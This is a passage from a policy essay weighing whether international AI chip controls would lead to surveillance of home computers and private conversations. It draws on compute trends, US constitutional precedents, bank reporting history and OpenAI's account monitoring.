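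Friedman observes that Plan A's parties would still have to trust the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the classification rules, and trust each other not to use inspections for spying. Users would have to trust the same things without taking part in the negotiations. No chip can determine what a classifier should count as suspicious, or stop a government from ordering a company to add a more intrusive program to the approved list.

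A public log like Apple's would make such an order hard to carry out in secret. The new program would need a new entry, and researchers could compare that program with the old one. A treaty could require such a log for all software that handles prompts, including the inspectors' own. A government could still choose to read people's conversations openly.

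## Whether controls would spread to home computers

The checks described so far apply only to data centres. They depend on dangerous AI needing thousands of chips in one place, and that need shrinks every year as algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that to keep a dangerous ability out of reach, governments would have to lower the legal limit on training as fast as the computing power needed for it fell, and inspect smaller and smaller groups of machines. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, but expects control through chips to become infeasible if one consumer graphics card is ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

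*Introducing Plan A* concedes much of this but says the danger would begin earlier, with hardware that a university might own. A country could then hide a few scattered supercomputers, so rivals could not verify that it was keeping a deal. Cheap measures could delay this, but preventing it altogether might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions".

### What home computers can do now

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander relies on four figures to answer the worry that controls would spread to home computers. An H100 costs $40,000. The largest training run spread over separate sites has reached about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a leading model. Training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world. At current growth rates, consumer computing power will not double until the mid-2030s.

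A computer's price is a good guide to whether it contains an AI chip, but not to what it can do. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* found that the best gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips and offered three to six times as much theoretical performance for the money. A card at a tenth of the price would have 30 to 60 per cent of the theoretical performance. The gap is wider in practice. IAPS expected data-centre chips to be about three times as fast as gaming cards at training large models in 2025, and five times as fast by 2035.

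AI chips are also getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that a dollar spent on them has bought 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023. At that rate, an H100's performance would cost $4,000 in about six years and $1,000 in about nine. Some people would buy them for home use, including one reader of Astral Codex Ten who would put AI chips in a home computer now if they were affordable.

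The 0.1 per cent figure agrees with Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), which put the largest internet runs at about a thousandth of the computing behind models such as xAI's Grok 4. The main obstacle is connection speed. Machines that train together normally exchange updates after every step, so training a model with 671 billion parameters over a typical home upload link would take 5,000 years. DiLoCo, a method that lets each machine take up to 500 steps between exchanges, would cut that to ten years, and participants can also compress what they send. But spreading the work wastes some computing. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that a run over 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as the same run in one building.

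Epoch AI expects such methods to work even for models as large as the leaders of 2025, and doubts only that volunteers will assemble enough chips this decade. Decentralised runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years, and the 0.1 per cent of December 2025 would already be about 0.4 per cent. Volunteers have assembled large amounts of computing power before. At its peak, Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' machines, could have performed 2 × 10^25 calculations in 100 days, about as many as it took to train GPT-4. But its tasks needed far less communication between machines than training does.

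The 5 to 10 per cent is the planners' own estimate, and a rough calculation supports it. If the world has about seven billion phones and computers, 500 million of them would be 7 per cent. For these to perform 6 × 10^26 calculations together in 100 days, each would have to do about 140 billion a second, perhaps a tenth of what a recent phone can do in theory. The gap leaves a reasonable allowance for slow connections.

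However, an average over all devices obscures how powerful the best gaming cards are. By IAPS's three-to-one ratio, 600,000 of them could match the 200,000 chips that xAI's Colossus had in March 2025. Someone who wanted to train a model on consumer hardware would buy these cards rather than phones. But 600,000 cards in one place would draw roughly as much electricity as Colossus, and someone would have to sell them. The authorities could look for bulk purchases and large power connections without monitoring households with one card.

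The forecast of a doubling by the mid-2030s is the least convincing of the four. It implies growth of about 8 per cent a year, which may be right for the number of devices, but each new device is also faster than the last. If consumer chips improved at half the pace of AI chips and people spent the same amount on them, the computing power sold each year would double in just over three years.

Comparisons with leading models are useful for judging whether someone could secretly rival the biggest companies. They are much less reassuring about a fixed danger, such as a model able to help design a pandemic virus, because the computing needed for that ability keeps falling even as leading models use more every year.

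### How fast the requirement falls

Suppose that training a dangerous ability takes 100,000 H100 chips today and that the requirement falls by two-thirds each year. It would take about 33,000 chips next year, 11,000 the year after and 410 after five years. The 100,000 chips cost $4 billion today. If hardware prices also fell at the rate given above, the equipment for the same job would cost about $2.2 million in five years. Many universities could afford that, but hardly any households could.

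The threefold rate is close to the rate measured across 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the computing needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7-fold each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold.

Newer measurements are mostly higher. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for the smallest model that reached a modest score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. Among major developers, the computing required fell 50-fold in about two years, or six- to sevenfold a year. On 16 H100s, that would cut three months' work to two days. When they included small developers, the fall was close to 8,000-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually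 be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated a fall of 16- to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025, depending on the averaging method.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed the evidence and called it "pretty shoddy". His best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. The table applies that range to the task that needs 100,000 chips today.

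| Yearly fall in computing needed | Chips needed after five years | Years until 16 chips are enough | Years until one chip is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3,125 | 12.6 | 16.6 |
| Threefold | 410 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| Tenfold | 1 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 50-fold | Less than 1 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

Plan A is meant to achieve its purpose within about a decade. At the old threefold rate, it would finish just before a single chip became enough, and at Ho's rate, it would finish years after.

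The last column is probably too pessimistic, because two things make measured progress look faster than it is. Some of that progress comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a large one, and the compute used to train the large model isn't counted. Developers also tune models to do well on tests. However, most estimates also miss some of the gains from post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason or follow instructions, which makes progress look slower. MIRI's figure includes these gains. Ho's tenfold figure allows for them by judgement, because developers publish too little data to measure them.

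The most important omission is scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses the theory that most progress came from a few methods that save far more computing on large training runs than on small ones. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less computing than an older design in a tiny run and 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. If this pattern is general, the savings are smaller on smaller machines, and the computing requirement would fall more slowly as it approached what a home computer can supply. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that progress of this kind would stall if nobody could scale up. But it also predicts that researchers limited to a fixed amount of computing, as they would be under a treaty, might learn to make much better use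 of small runs.

Even at the threefold rate, after five years it would take only between one device in 4,900 and one in 2,400, or about 1.4 to 2.9 million machines, to match one of today's leading models. Alexander is confident that no government could secretly enlist 5 to 10 per cent of the world's computers. Enlisting a couple of million seems more feasible, since the Conficker worm infected several million without their owners' consent in 2009.

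Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. Barnett points out that if a dangerous model leaked, governments would therefore have to control even small clusters to contain it. Plan A's ban on new open-weight models makes such a leak less likely but does not prevent theft.

### Production permits and weaker chips

Plan A's fallback applies if production of consumer hardware looks likely to reach about twice its current level. Governments could then cap how much consumer computing power manufacturers make and issue permits for it. A company that wanted to make more would have to buy permits from another, and customers would pay for them through higher laptop prices. Chips redesigned so they can't train AI would need no permits, which would give manufacturers a reason to switch to them.

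This cap would intrude little on privacy, because officials would count chips at the factory and nobody would need a licence to own a phone. But its trigger depends on how much hardware companies make, and better algorithms make existing hardware more dangerous even if nobody produces more. If algorithms improved threefold each year, today's phones and computers would gain as much training ability in under eight months as if their number had doubled. So the cap helps only if something else slows algorithmic progress.

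The redesign is difficult because drawing a game's graphics and training a model both largely involve multiplying and adding many numbers at once. Designers can't remove that ability, but they can leave out features that training needs more than games do, such as large memory, fast links to other chips and special circuits for AI arithmetic. Companies already have a commercial reason to do some of this. IAPS reports that Nvidia has artificially limited the AI performance of some consumer cards, which encourages businesses to buy its more expensive data-centre products.

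Consumers want AI on their own devices, so the natural compromise would be a chip that runs models well but trains them badly. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting problems and learning from its scores, undermines this compromise. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which is ordinary inference. In INTELLECT-2, a decentralised training run that Epoch AI describes, the machines that generated attempts used four times as much computing as those that updated the model. A home chip that was good at inference could therefore do most of the computing for this kind of training. A chip that was useless for such training would also run AI badly, so its owner would have to send private questions to a data centre.

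### Gaming cards under export rules and mining limits

The performance limit in the US export rules of October 2023 covered a consumer graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 4090. Within three months, Nvidia had announced a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with about 11 per cent fewer processing cores. In January 2025 it introduced the RTX 5090 D, which kept the graphics cores of the full model but had about 29 per cent less AI performance. A manufacturer can therefore weaken a card for AI with almost no effect on games. But a card with 29 per cent less AI performance can still train AI, and threefold yearly progress in algorithms would make up for the loss in less than four months.

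The 2023 rules did not lead to any monitoring of people who play games. They applied to exports, and gaming cards could qualify for an exception because Nvidia had not "designed or marketed" them for data centres. IAPS advised keeping that distinction for now because nobody had proposed a technical definition that chip designers couldn't get round. It also cited reports of Chinese workshops rebuilding gaming cards with more memory to suit AI better. Both findings are problems for a redesign, which would need a technical definition and would have to withstand physical modification.

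Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining, meant to leave more graphics cards for gamers, fared worse. In February 2021 the company released the RTX 3060 with software and firmware that detected the mining of Ethereum, then the most profitable currency to mine on such cards, and roughly halved its speed. A month later Nvidia accidentally published a driver that removed the restriction, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the limited cards. A lock on AI training would probably be harder to maintain, because training takes many forms, while Ethereum mining was one well-known calculation. The attacker might also be a government rather than people seeking modest profits. A software lock would probably not last, so a redesign would have to leave circuits out of the chip.

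### A limit of sixteen chips

The draft treaty in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer to reaching home computers. It would require any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a monitored facility. It would also ban training runs above 10^24 calculations and require monitoring of those above 10^22. Sixteen H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 calculations and about a week to reach 10^22.

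Plan A, by contrast, could still work if 1.5 per cent of AI chips went untracked. On its forecast for 2029, that could be about four million H100-equivalents. The difference shows how much less hidden computing MIRI thinks is safe, although Plan A's figure is an expected leak and MIRI's is a legal limit.

The draft treaty's limit is 16 H100s, a number chosen partly to leave hobbyists alone, and very few individuals own that many. But its definition of an AI chip can include hardware designed for other purposes if people can effectively repurpose it. If that covered gaming cards, about 48 RTX 4090s would reach the limit, so a large internet café could exceed it. According to the draft, the limit may have to come down to eight H100s, or 24 such cards. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower it immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would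 have to agree to keep the change.

If governments cut the limit by a factor of three each year to keep pace with algorithms, a single RTX 4090 would exceed it after three and a half years. Scher and colleagues write that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if algorithms kept improving this way, that it is unclear whether anyone could monitor them, and that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable".

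Decentralised training would make the treaty harder to enforce even sooner. The largest training runs over the internet that Epoch AI found in 2025 used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 calculations, already above the monitoring threshold. A network as fast as Folding@home at its peak could in theory perform 20 times the banned amount in 100 days. The draft forbids linking small clusters to get round the limit, but somebody would have to detect the links. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, or giving the job to intelligence agencies. Searching internet traffic for signs of training comes closer than any other measure in these plans to the surveillance of homes that critics fear. It wouldn't require anyone to read messages, but it would cover every household's connection.

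The draft would mainly restrict research, to keep the computing power needed for dangerous AI from falling to what a home computer can supply. It would ban work that makes general AI more capable, and inspectors would regularly interview researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work. They would lose some of their freedom to study and publish, but billions of computer owners would be spared controls.

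Plan A would also slow progress in algorithms, but it would make companies publish what they discover. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought this was backwards, because a published method could make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Kokotajlo replied that stopping researchers from talking to each other would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to stricter rules if there were political support and a way to limit the harm. The commenter has a point about home computers, since everyone with a gaming card could read the published methods. However, Barnett warns that restricting human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

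## What the law lets inspectors see and keep

Ramez Naam objects that Plan A goes against the spirit of the US Constitution. Judges ruling on a chip law would rely more on precedent, and courts have treated factory floors, company files and private conversations very differently.

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. Police who want to search a home normally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause to believe it contains evidence of a crime. Safety inspectors can rarely show that, because they visit buildings in turn, without suspecting any particular one. In Camara v. Municipal Court (1967), the Supreme Court allowed them a warrant that is easier to get. The inspector only has to show a judge that the building was chosen under a reasonable general plan for inspections.

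### Junkyards, hotels and data centres

Some businesses get even less protection. In 1982, five police officers entered a Brooklyn junkyard and asked the owner for his licence and his list of vehicles. He had neither. They checked serial numbers and found stolen cars. The Supreme Court upheld the search in *New York v. Burger* (1987) because the owner of a "closely regulated" business has a weaker expectation of privacy. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the trade, and the scheme must need inspections without warrants. The statute must also substitute for a warrant by giving owners notice and limiting the time, place and scope of inspections. If a scheme meets these conditions, police may carry out the inspections and use what they find in a prosecution.

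The LibreTexts chapter *Administrative Searches* finds it "somewhat implausible" that junkyards were closely regulated. Lower courts have gone much further, adding trades such as barbershops, funeral homes, banks and dog breeders to the category, according to *Warrantless Inspections of Businesses* by the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against such searches.

Los Angeles made hotels record their guests' names, addresses and cars, and show the register to any police officer who asked. A hotelier who refused could go to jail for six months. In City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the Supreme Court struck the rule down because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they had to comply. The Court noted that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries (liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards) and declined to add hotels.

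A cloud company is more like the hotel than the junkyard, and the records required by a know-your-customer rule are much like a guest register. Under Patel, Congress could probably make the company keep those records, but the company could ask a judge to review a demand for them before paying any penalty. The right in that case belonged to the hotels, not to their guests.

It is harder to predict whether courts would treat chip factories and data centres as closely regulated. A Kansas kennel owner challenged a law that required him to open his premises within 30 minutes of an inspector's arrival. The Tenth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, sent the case back for a decision on whether his business was closely regulated. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's summary, the relevant factors include the history of warrantless inspections in the trade, how extensive the rules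 are, whether other places have similar rules, and the threat the trade poses.

History counts against treating AI chips as a closely regulated industry, because American chip factories have never had such inspections. But a new industry can qualify quickly. New York's first legal recreational cannabis shop opened in December 2022, and by June 2026 a state appeals court had upheld warrantless inspections of cannabis shops. The shops in that case hardly disputed that their trade was closely regulated. A chip factory would probably qualify too, once Congress had passed detailed licensing rules and explained the danger. The case for inspecting an ordinary data centre is weaker, because it may hold hospital records and online shops as well as AI. Congress would have to limit the rule to buildings with large numbers of AI chips.

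Even if a data centre qualified, the exception rests on the owner's decision to enter a regulated trade, and a chatbot's users made no such decision. In Stoner v. California (1964), the Court held that a hotel clerk could not consent to a search of a guest's room. By the same reasoning, an inspector who may count a company's chips has no automatic right to read its customers' conversations. Regulators tend to blur this distinction. Hans (2018), in *Curing Administrative Search Decay*, warned that companies such as Uber and Airbnb were giving governments more data on individuals than ever "under the guise of regulatory oversight".

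### From bank records to phone location

Users' conversations raise a second difficulty because companies hold them. In United States v. Miller (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank's customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in cheques and deposit slips held by the bank, because he had shared them with the bank voluntarily. Three years later it ruled the same way on the phone numbers a person dials. Under this "third-party doctrine", police could get such records without a warrant. If the doctrine applied to everything a company holds, it would include records of nearly everything people do with AI.

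The Court limited the doctrine in Carpenter v. United States (2018). Police had obtained seven days of a robbery suspect's phone location records without a warrant. The justices held that this was a search because the records gave an intimate picture of his life and nobody can take part in modern society without creating such records.

The Supreme Court extended that protection in *Chatrie v. United States* on June 29, 2026. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union, police got a warrant for Google's data on every phone within 150 metres around the time of the robbery. Google supplied anonymous records for 19 users, and officers narrowed these to three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to matter and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on the service that collected it. Six justices agreed that the police had carried out a search, five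 of them for the reasons in the main opinion.

That opinion helps AI users in two ways. The Supreme Court compared Chatrie's location history to emails, documents and photographs, which people reasonably see as their own even when they are on Google's servers. A saved chatbot conversation fits that description well. The Court also refused to exempt small amounts of data, so an inspector who read one conversation in a million would still be searching that one.

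The ruling doesn't settle whether people can expect privacy in their prompts. In 2025, Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally lack a reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches, according to Fallon, a lawyer at the firm Robinson+Cole. Prompts are much like search queries, but people put far more into prompts. The Pennsylvania court also ruled before Chatrie, so its reasoning now looks open to challenge.

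Chatrie himself may gain nothing from the ruling. The trial judge found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. The Supreme Court left both the good-faith question and the warrant's validity to the lower court.

### A location, a log and a prompt

A chip's location is the easiest of the three records for the government to get. The reasoning of Carpenter barely applies, because that case concerned records of a person's movements, and a processor in a rack doesn't travel with anyone. Foreign buyers have even less protection, since the Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment did not cover a search of a Mexican citizen's property in Mexico. The Fourth Amendment would therefore pose little threat to the Chip Security Act, which concerns exports.

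The answer could change if the chip were in someone's house. In 1984 the Court held that police conducted a search when they used a radio beeper to learn that an object was inside a home. A location check accurate only to 100 km would not reveal whether a chip was in a home, but one linked to a household's network address might. Extending location checks to gaming cards would raise much stronger constitutional objections than using them for data centres.

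A training log belongs to a company, and companies have long had to keep records for regulators. As Sastry and colleagues describe, President Biden's 2023 executive order told AI developers to notify the government before a frontier training run and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Plan A would make developers publish their methods, and they would have a better case against that than against keeping records, because trade secrets are property and the Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes property. In 2002, a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of cigarettes. However, the Supreme Court had held in 1984 that a pesticide maker could not complain about disclosure if it knew the terms when it handed over its data in return for a licence. Congress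 could try to write Plan A's rules the same way, making disclosure a stated condition of a licence.

Plan A's ban on new open-weight models mainly raises a First Amendment question. Around 2000, appeals courts held that encryption source code was speech because engineers use it to explain ideas to each other. Model weights are a harder case because nobody can read them, although a researcher who publishes them is communicating something.

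Whether inspecting prompts counts as a search depends largely on what the inspecting machine reports. The Court has held that a drug dog's sniff of a car or suitcase is not a search, because it reveals only whether there is contraband inside. The government could argue the same for a sealed computer that outputs only "pass" or "fail". That argument is fairly strong for a program that checks whether the declared model produced a batch of answers, but weak for a classifier that looks for dangerous conversations and sends suspicious ones to a person, because most of the conversations it flagged would be lawful.

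The purpose of the check also matters. The Court has allowed police to stop every driver at a checkpoint to look for drunkenness, but in Indianapolis v. Edmond (2000) it rejected checkpoints meant to find drugs, because their main purpose was ordinary crime control. Under that distinction, a check for secret training could be allowed, but scanning everyone's conversations for evidence of crime probably would not be, at least without a warrant.

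### New York's prescription file

Chip controls would also create a central register, and the closest precedent is Whalen v. Roe (1977). New York made doctors send the state a copy of every prescription for the most tightly controlled medicines, with the patient's name, address and age. The state received about 100,000 forms a month, and clerks recorded the details on magnetic tape. Patients and doctors sued, arguing that people would avoid drugs they needed for fear that the state would label them addicts.

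The Court upheld the law unanimously, but it relied heavily on how the state protected the data and limited its use. The state kept the forms in an alarmed room behind a locked wire fence and destroyed them after five years. The computer had no outside connection while processing the tapes. Disclosing a patient's identity was a crime. Only 17 employees and 24 investigators had access, and in the first 20 months they used the data in two investigations of patients. The Court expressly left open how it would rule on a system without comparable security.

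Under Whalen, New York could keep a file of named patients, so Congress could almost certainly keep one of companies and their chips. Courts would probably accept the domestic register more readily than any other part of Plan A. Whalen gives much less support to a store of prompts, which would hold people's words instead of one fact about their medicine.

Later cases have also weakened the protection such files seemed to have. New Hampshire law required police to get a court order, based on probable cause, before they could see the state's prescription database. In 2022 a federal appeals court let the DEA obtain a patient's records from it with an administrative subpoena, which the agency issues itself. If one government promises to limit access to a register it keeps, that promise may not bind another government that wants the records.

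### What happened to the $10,000 report

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 shows how a register can grow while its main rule stays the same. Congress passed the Act largely to catch criminals and tax evaders hiding money in secret foreign accounts. In 1972 the Treasury told banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, then enough to buy two or three new cars. The threshold has never changed. If it had kept up with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

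Banks filed 9 million of these reports in 1992, according to GAO's *Money Laundering* (1993), and over 15 million in 2006, according to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2008). FinCEN, the Treasury office that collects them, reports a total of 21.5 million for the 2025 fiscal year. Adjusting the threshold for inflation would have eliminated at least 90 per cent of the reports in every year since 2014.

Inflation has also changed which customers are in the files. In 1992, only about 800,000 reports did not involve a business. Between 2014 and 2023 the average was about 6.7 million a year, though the figures are comparable only if GAO counted businesses the same way both times. A rule that had mostly covered companies came to cover millions of private people as well, without Congress having to vote on the change.

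Officials did expand the rule in other ways. Casinos and money-transfer firms now have to report as well. Since 1987, banks have had to add up a customer's transactions over a day. The form has grown to 57 fields, including email address and gender. In 1992 Congress also authorised reports of merely suspicious activity, and there were 4.8 million of these in 2025. The threshold for banks is $5,000, and they may not tell the customer about the report.

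New York's prescription file was open to 41 people. FinCEN (2025) counted over 12,000 authorised users of its database in the 2024 fiscal year, and by 2025 they came from 464 federal, state and local agencies. These agencies can search it without a warrant, and they made 63.9 million searches in 2025. About 96 per cent of those came from federal agencies that search the data through their own systems. Yet in 2023 law enforcement looked at less than 3 per cent of the currency reports from the previous ten years, and the rest stay on file in case they are wanted later.

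Police find the system useful, and a higher threshold would make it less so. The IRS found that the median transaction in the reports its criminal investigators used was a little over $12,000, so a threshold of $72,880 would exclude most of them. The system does not always grow, however. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is considering higher thresholds. FinCEN has also dropped a six-year-old plan to collect identifying details on much smaller cross-border payments, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

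The limit in a chip law would drift faster than the $10,000 bank threshold. Inflation took 51 years to cut that threshold's real value to about a seventh. At the 49 per cent yearly improvement in chips that Epoch AI measured, the price of a fixed amount of computing falls that far in five years. A limit that catches only large companies today would soon catch small ones. Congress could protect bank customers by indexing the threshold to inflation. The simplest equivalent for chips would be to raise the limit as hardware gets cheaper, but people who fear that better algorithms will make small clusters dangerous want to lower it.

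### How chemical inspectors protect trade secrets

The United States already lets foreign inspectors into private factories. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, inspectors from an international organisation in The Hague visit chemical plants to confirm that they are not making weapons. Because companies worried about losing their recipes, the treaty includes a procedure called managed access. In a challenge inspection, which one country requests because it suspects another of cheating, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also insist that the inspectors test samples only for the presence or absence of listed chemicals, using a "blinded" mode on their instruments that shows only matches with the list.

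That mode, which chemists have used for years, is a working example of an inspection that reveals little more than a verdict. It is harder to copy for AI because a chemical plant can switch off its computers while inspectors examine the tanks, but inspectors at a data centre need to examine the computers themselves.

American law adds a warrant requirement to the treaty's rules. The Senate insisted on Fourth Amendment protection before it agreed to the treaty, and Congress wrote the rules into a 1998 law. The government first asks the plant's owner for consent. If the owner refuses a routine visit, officials need an administrative warrant and must explain to a judge how they chose the site. For a challenge inspection, they need a criminal warrant based on probable cause. No country requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well these rules would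 work in a crisis.

A chip treaty could adopt the same rules, which would answer much of the constitutional objection to Chinese auditors in American data centres. But China might not have evidence that would satisfy an American judge, or might not want to reveal how it obtained that evidence. The 1998 act also lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. If a chip law contained that clause, either side could use it to hide what the other most wanted to see.

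### Safeguards in the text of a law

Limits on how officials use inspection data would need to be stricter than the Constitution requires, because Burger lets police use whatever an inspection turns up. A chip law could bar officials from using the data for anything except enforcing the chip rules, and make it inadmissible in court for any other purpose, even if the officers acted in good faith. But Congress can repeal such a limit. Census answers were confidential by law until a wartime act suspended that protection in 1942, and in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in Washington.

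Deletion dates are harder to undo, because a later government can't recover deleted records. When an American passes the background check to buy a gun, the FBI must destroy the identifying details within 24 hours. Federal law also forbids a national register of gun owners, so dealers keep the sales records and investigators trace one gun at a time. Chip sellers could keep customer records in the same way. But officials don't always obey such rules. GAO found in 2016 that the federal firearms agency had kept more than 10,000 names beyond its own two-year limit.

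If a chip law splits a decryption key, the holders should be more independent than the two agencies that held the parts of the Clipper chip's key, which both answered to the president. The law could give one part to a court and another to the company or the user, so that no official could open a record alone. Google went further with its location data. According to a footnote in the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States*, it moved the records from its own servers to users' devices in July 2025, and it says it can no longer answer the kind of warrant police used to find Chatrie.

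Public audits could show whether officials obeyed the other rules. Auditors should count searches as well as records, and include any copies that agencies make of the data. GAO reported that nine federal agencies could download FinCEN's data into their own systems, and that FinCEN did not track how they used it there. The auditor also needs protection from the people it audits. In January 2025, President Trump removed three members of the board that reviews the privacy effects of counter-terrorism programmes, which left it without a quorum.

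All of this depends on judges who can rule against the government. China's constitution protects the privacy of correspondence except in cases of state security and criminal investigation, and no Chinese court can strike down a statute. A treaty could require China to use the same deletion rules and sealed equipment as the United States. American inspectors could check that equipment, but they could not stop Beijing from fitting a second tap, which it can already do without a treaty.

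Other countries have some influence because companies want access to their customers. In 2020 the European Union's highest court cancelled an agreement on data transfers to the United States because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection, and the US government later offered new safeguards to restore the flow of data. A Chinese AI company that wanted European customers might have to keep their conversations outside China, on servers that the Chinese government could not order it to open, but this would not protect its customers in China.

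## Whether privacy would fare better without chip controls

Supporters of Plan A say that its critics should compare it with the future that would otherwise happen, rather than with the present or an ideal. AI companies already scan their users' conversations, and governments are already asking for more of the data those companies hold. Privacy could therefore shrink a good deal even without chip licensing.

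### Fewer companies and fewer countries

Kokotajlo made this argument in his reply to the critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, where he asked whether surveillance would be any less bad under the other plans the AI Futures Project has considered. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh's guest post on the group's blog, describes three of those plans, and the planners have added a fourth.

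| Plan | What would happen |
|---|---|
| B | The US government backs American AI projects, sabotages Chinese ones and spends the resulting lead on safety research |
| C | Companies race with little government involvement, and a leader that worries about safety gathers computing power so that it can slow down later |
| D | Companies race, and only a handful of employees at the leading one work on the dangers |
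| S | Governments shut down the development of more powerful AI |

Kokotajlo thinks surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D because fewer companies and countries would have leading AI, and the public would know much less about how companies trained it and how officials regulated it. That would make it easier for companies and officials to abuse their power. Alexander expects an uncontrolled race to involve one or two countries with about three big laboratories each, compared with 10 to 15 companies in three to five countries under Plan A. Marsh adds that in a national race, leaders could claim that secrecy was strategically necessary and that openness would slow the country down.

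This is a good argument about who controls AI systems. If companies had to publish their training methods, for example, outsiders would be more likely to notice that someone had trained a chatbot to inform on its users. But published training methods don't show which conversations the police have read. The number of companies also matters less to a user than the number of governments with power over them. An American with a dozen chatbots to choose from gains little privacy if the US government can tap the data centres where they all run.

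Plan S is the only alternative that Kokotajlo says has a serious claim to being less frightening than Plan A on surveillance, but it would need chip controls too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which is close to Plan S, would require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s.

### What OpenAI already reads

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company monitors ChatGPT. Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, analyse what users write and how they behave. When a system flags something, trained staff read it in context and look for patterns in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, refer it for deeper investigation or ban the user. The company tells the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. In rare cases it also alerts the parents of a teenager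 who seems to be in acute distress, though parents can't read the conversations.

Alexander uses this monitoring to argue that the surveillance people fear from Plan A already exists. He exaggerates in suggesting that users are reported to the government if they "say anything wrong", since OpenAI handles most cases, including bans for violence, without reporting the user. But he is right that company employees read some private conversations and decide whether the police should see them.

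### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Ali's *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. OpenAI then disclosed that it had banned the attacker's account in June 2025. This was the case that about a dozen employees had debated.

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's head of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the attacker's account and that human reviewers had found no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for telling the police (O'Leary, 2026). The attacker had also used a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who come back, but it discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public.

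The company has since become more willing to report people. Its staff can now refer a case even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and O'Leary wrote that they would report the June 2025 account if they found it today. According to the letter, work on these criteria dated from "several months" earlier, so the change had apparently begun before the shooting. O'Leary didn't say whether the company had applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned.

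OpenAI also promised Canadian police a direct point of contact, and The Next Web (2026) reported in April that the company had set one up with the RCMP, the national police force. The letter came two days after ministers met the company's representatives. No new law required any of these changes. Real attacks are so rare that most of the extra people the company reports will probably be harmless.

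### Two Canadian bills

In June 2026 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which would regulate chatbots as well as social media. If a user expressed an intention to commit suicide or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with a human available. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) calls this "almost certainly" a response to Tumbler Ridge. The largest administrative penalty would be $10 million or 3 per cent of the company's global revenue, whichever is greater.

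A chatbot could obey this rule without storing anything, because the model already processes each message to answer it. The bill also doesn't require companies to call the police. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34*, they would have to describe any procedure they have for going to the police and disclose how often they use it. GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* notes that the new regulator could issue guidance on when companies should go to the police. Companies might treat such guidance as an order.

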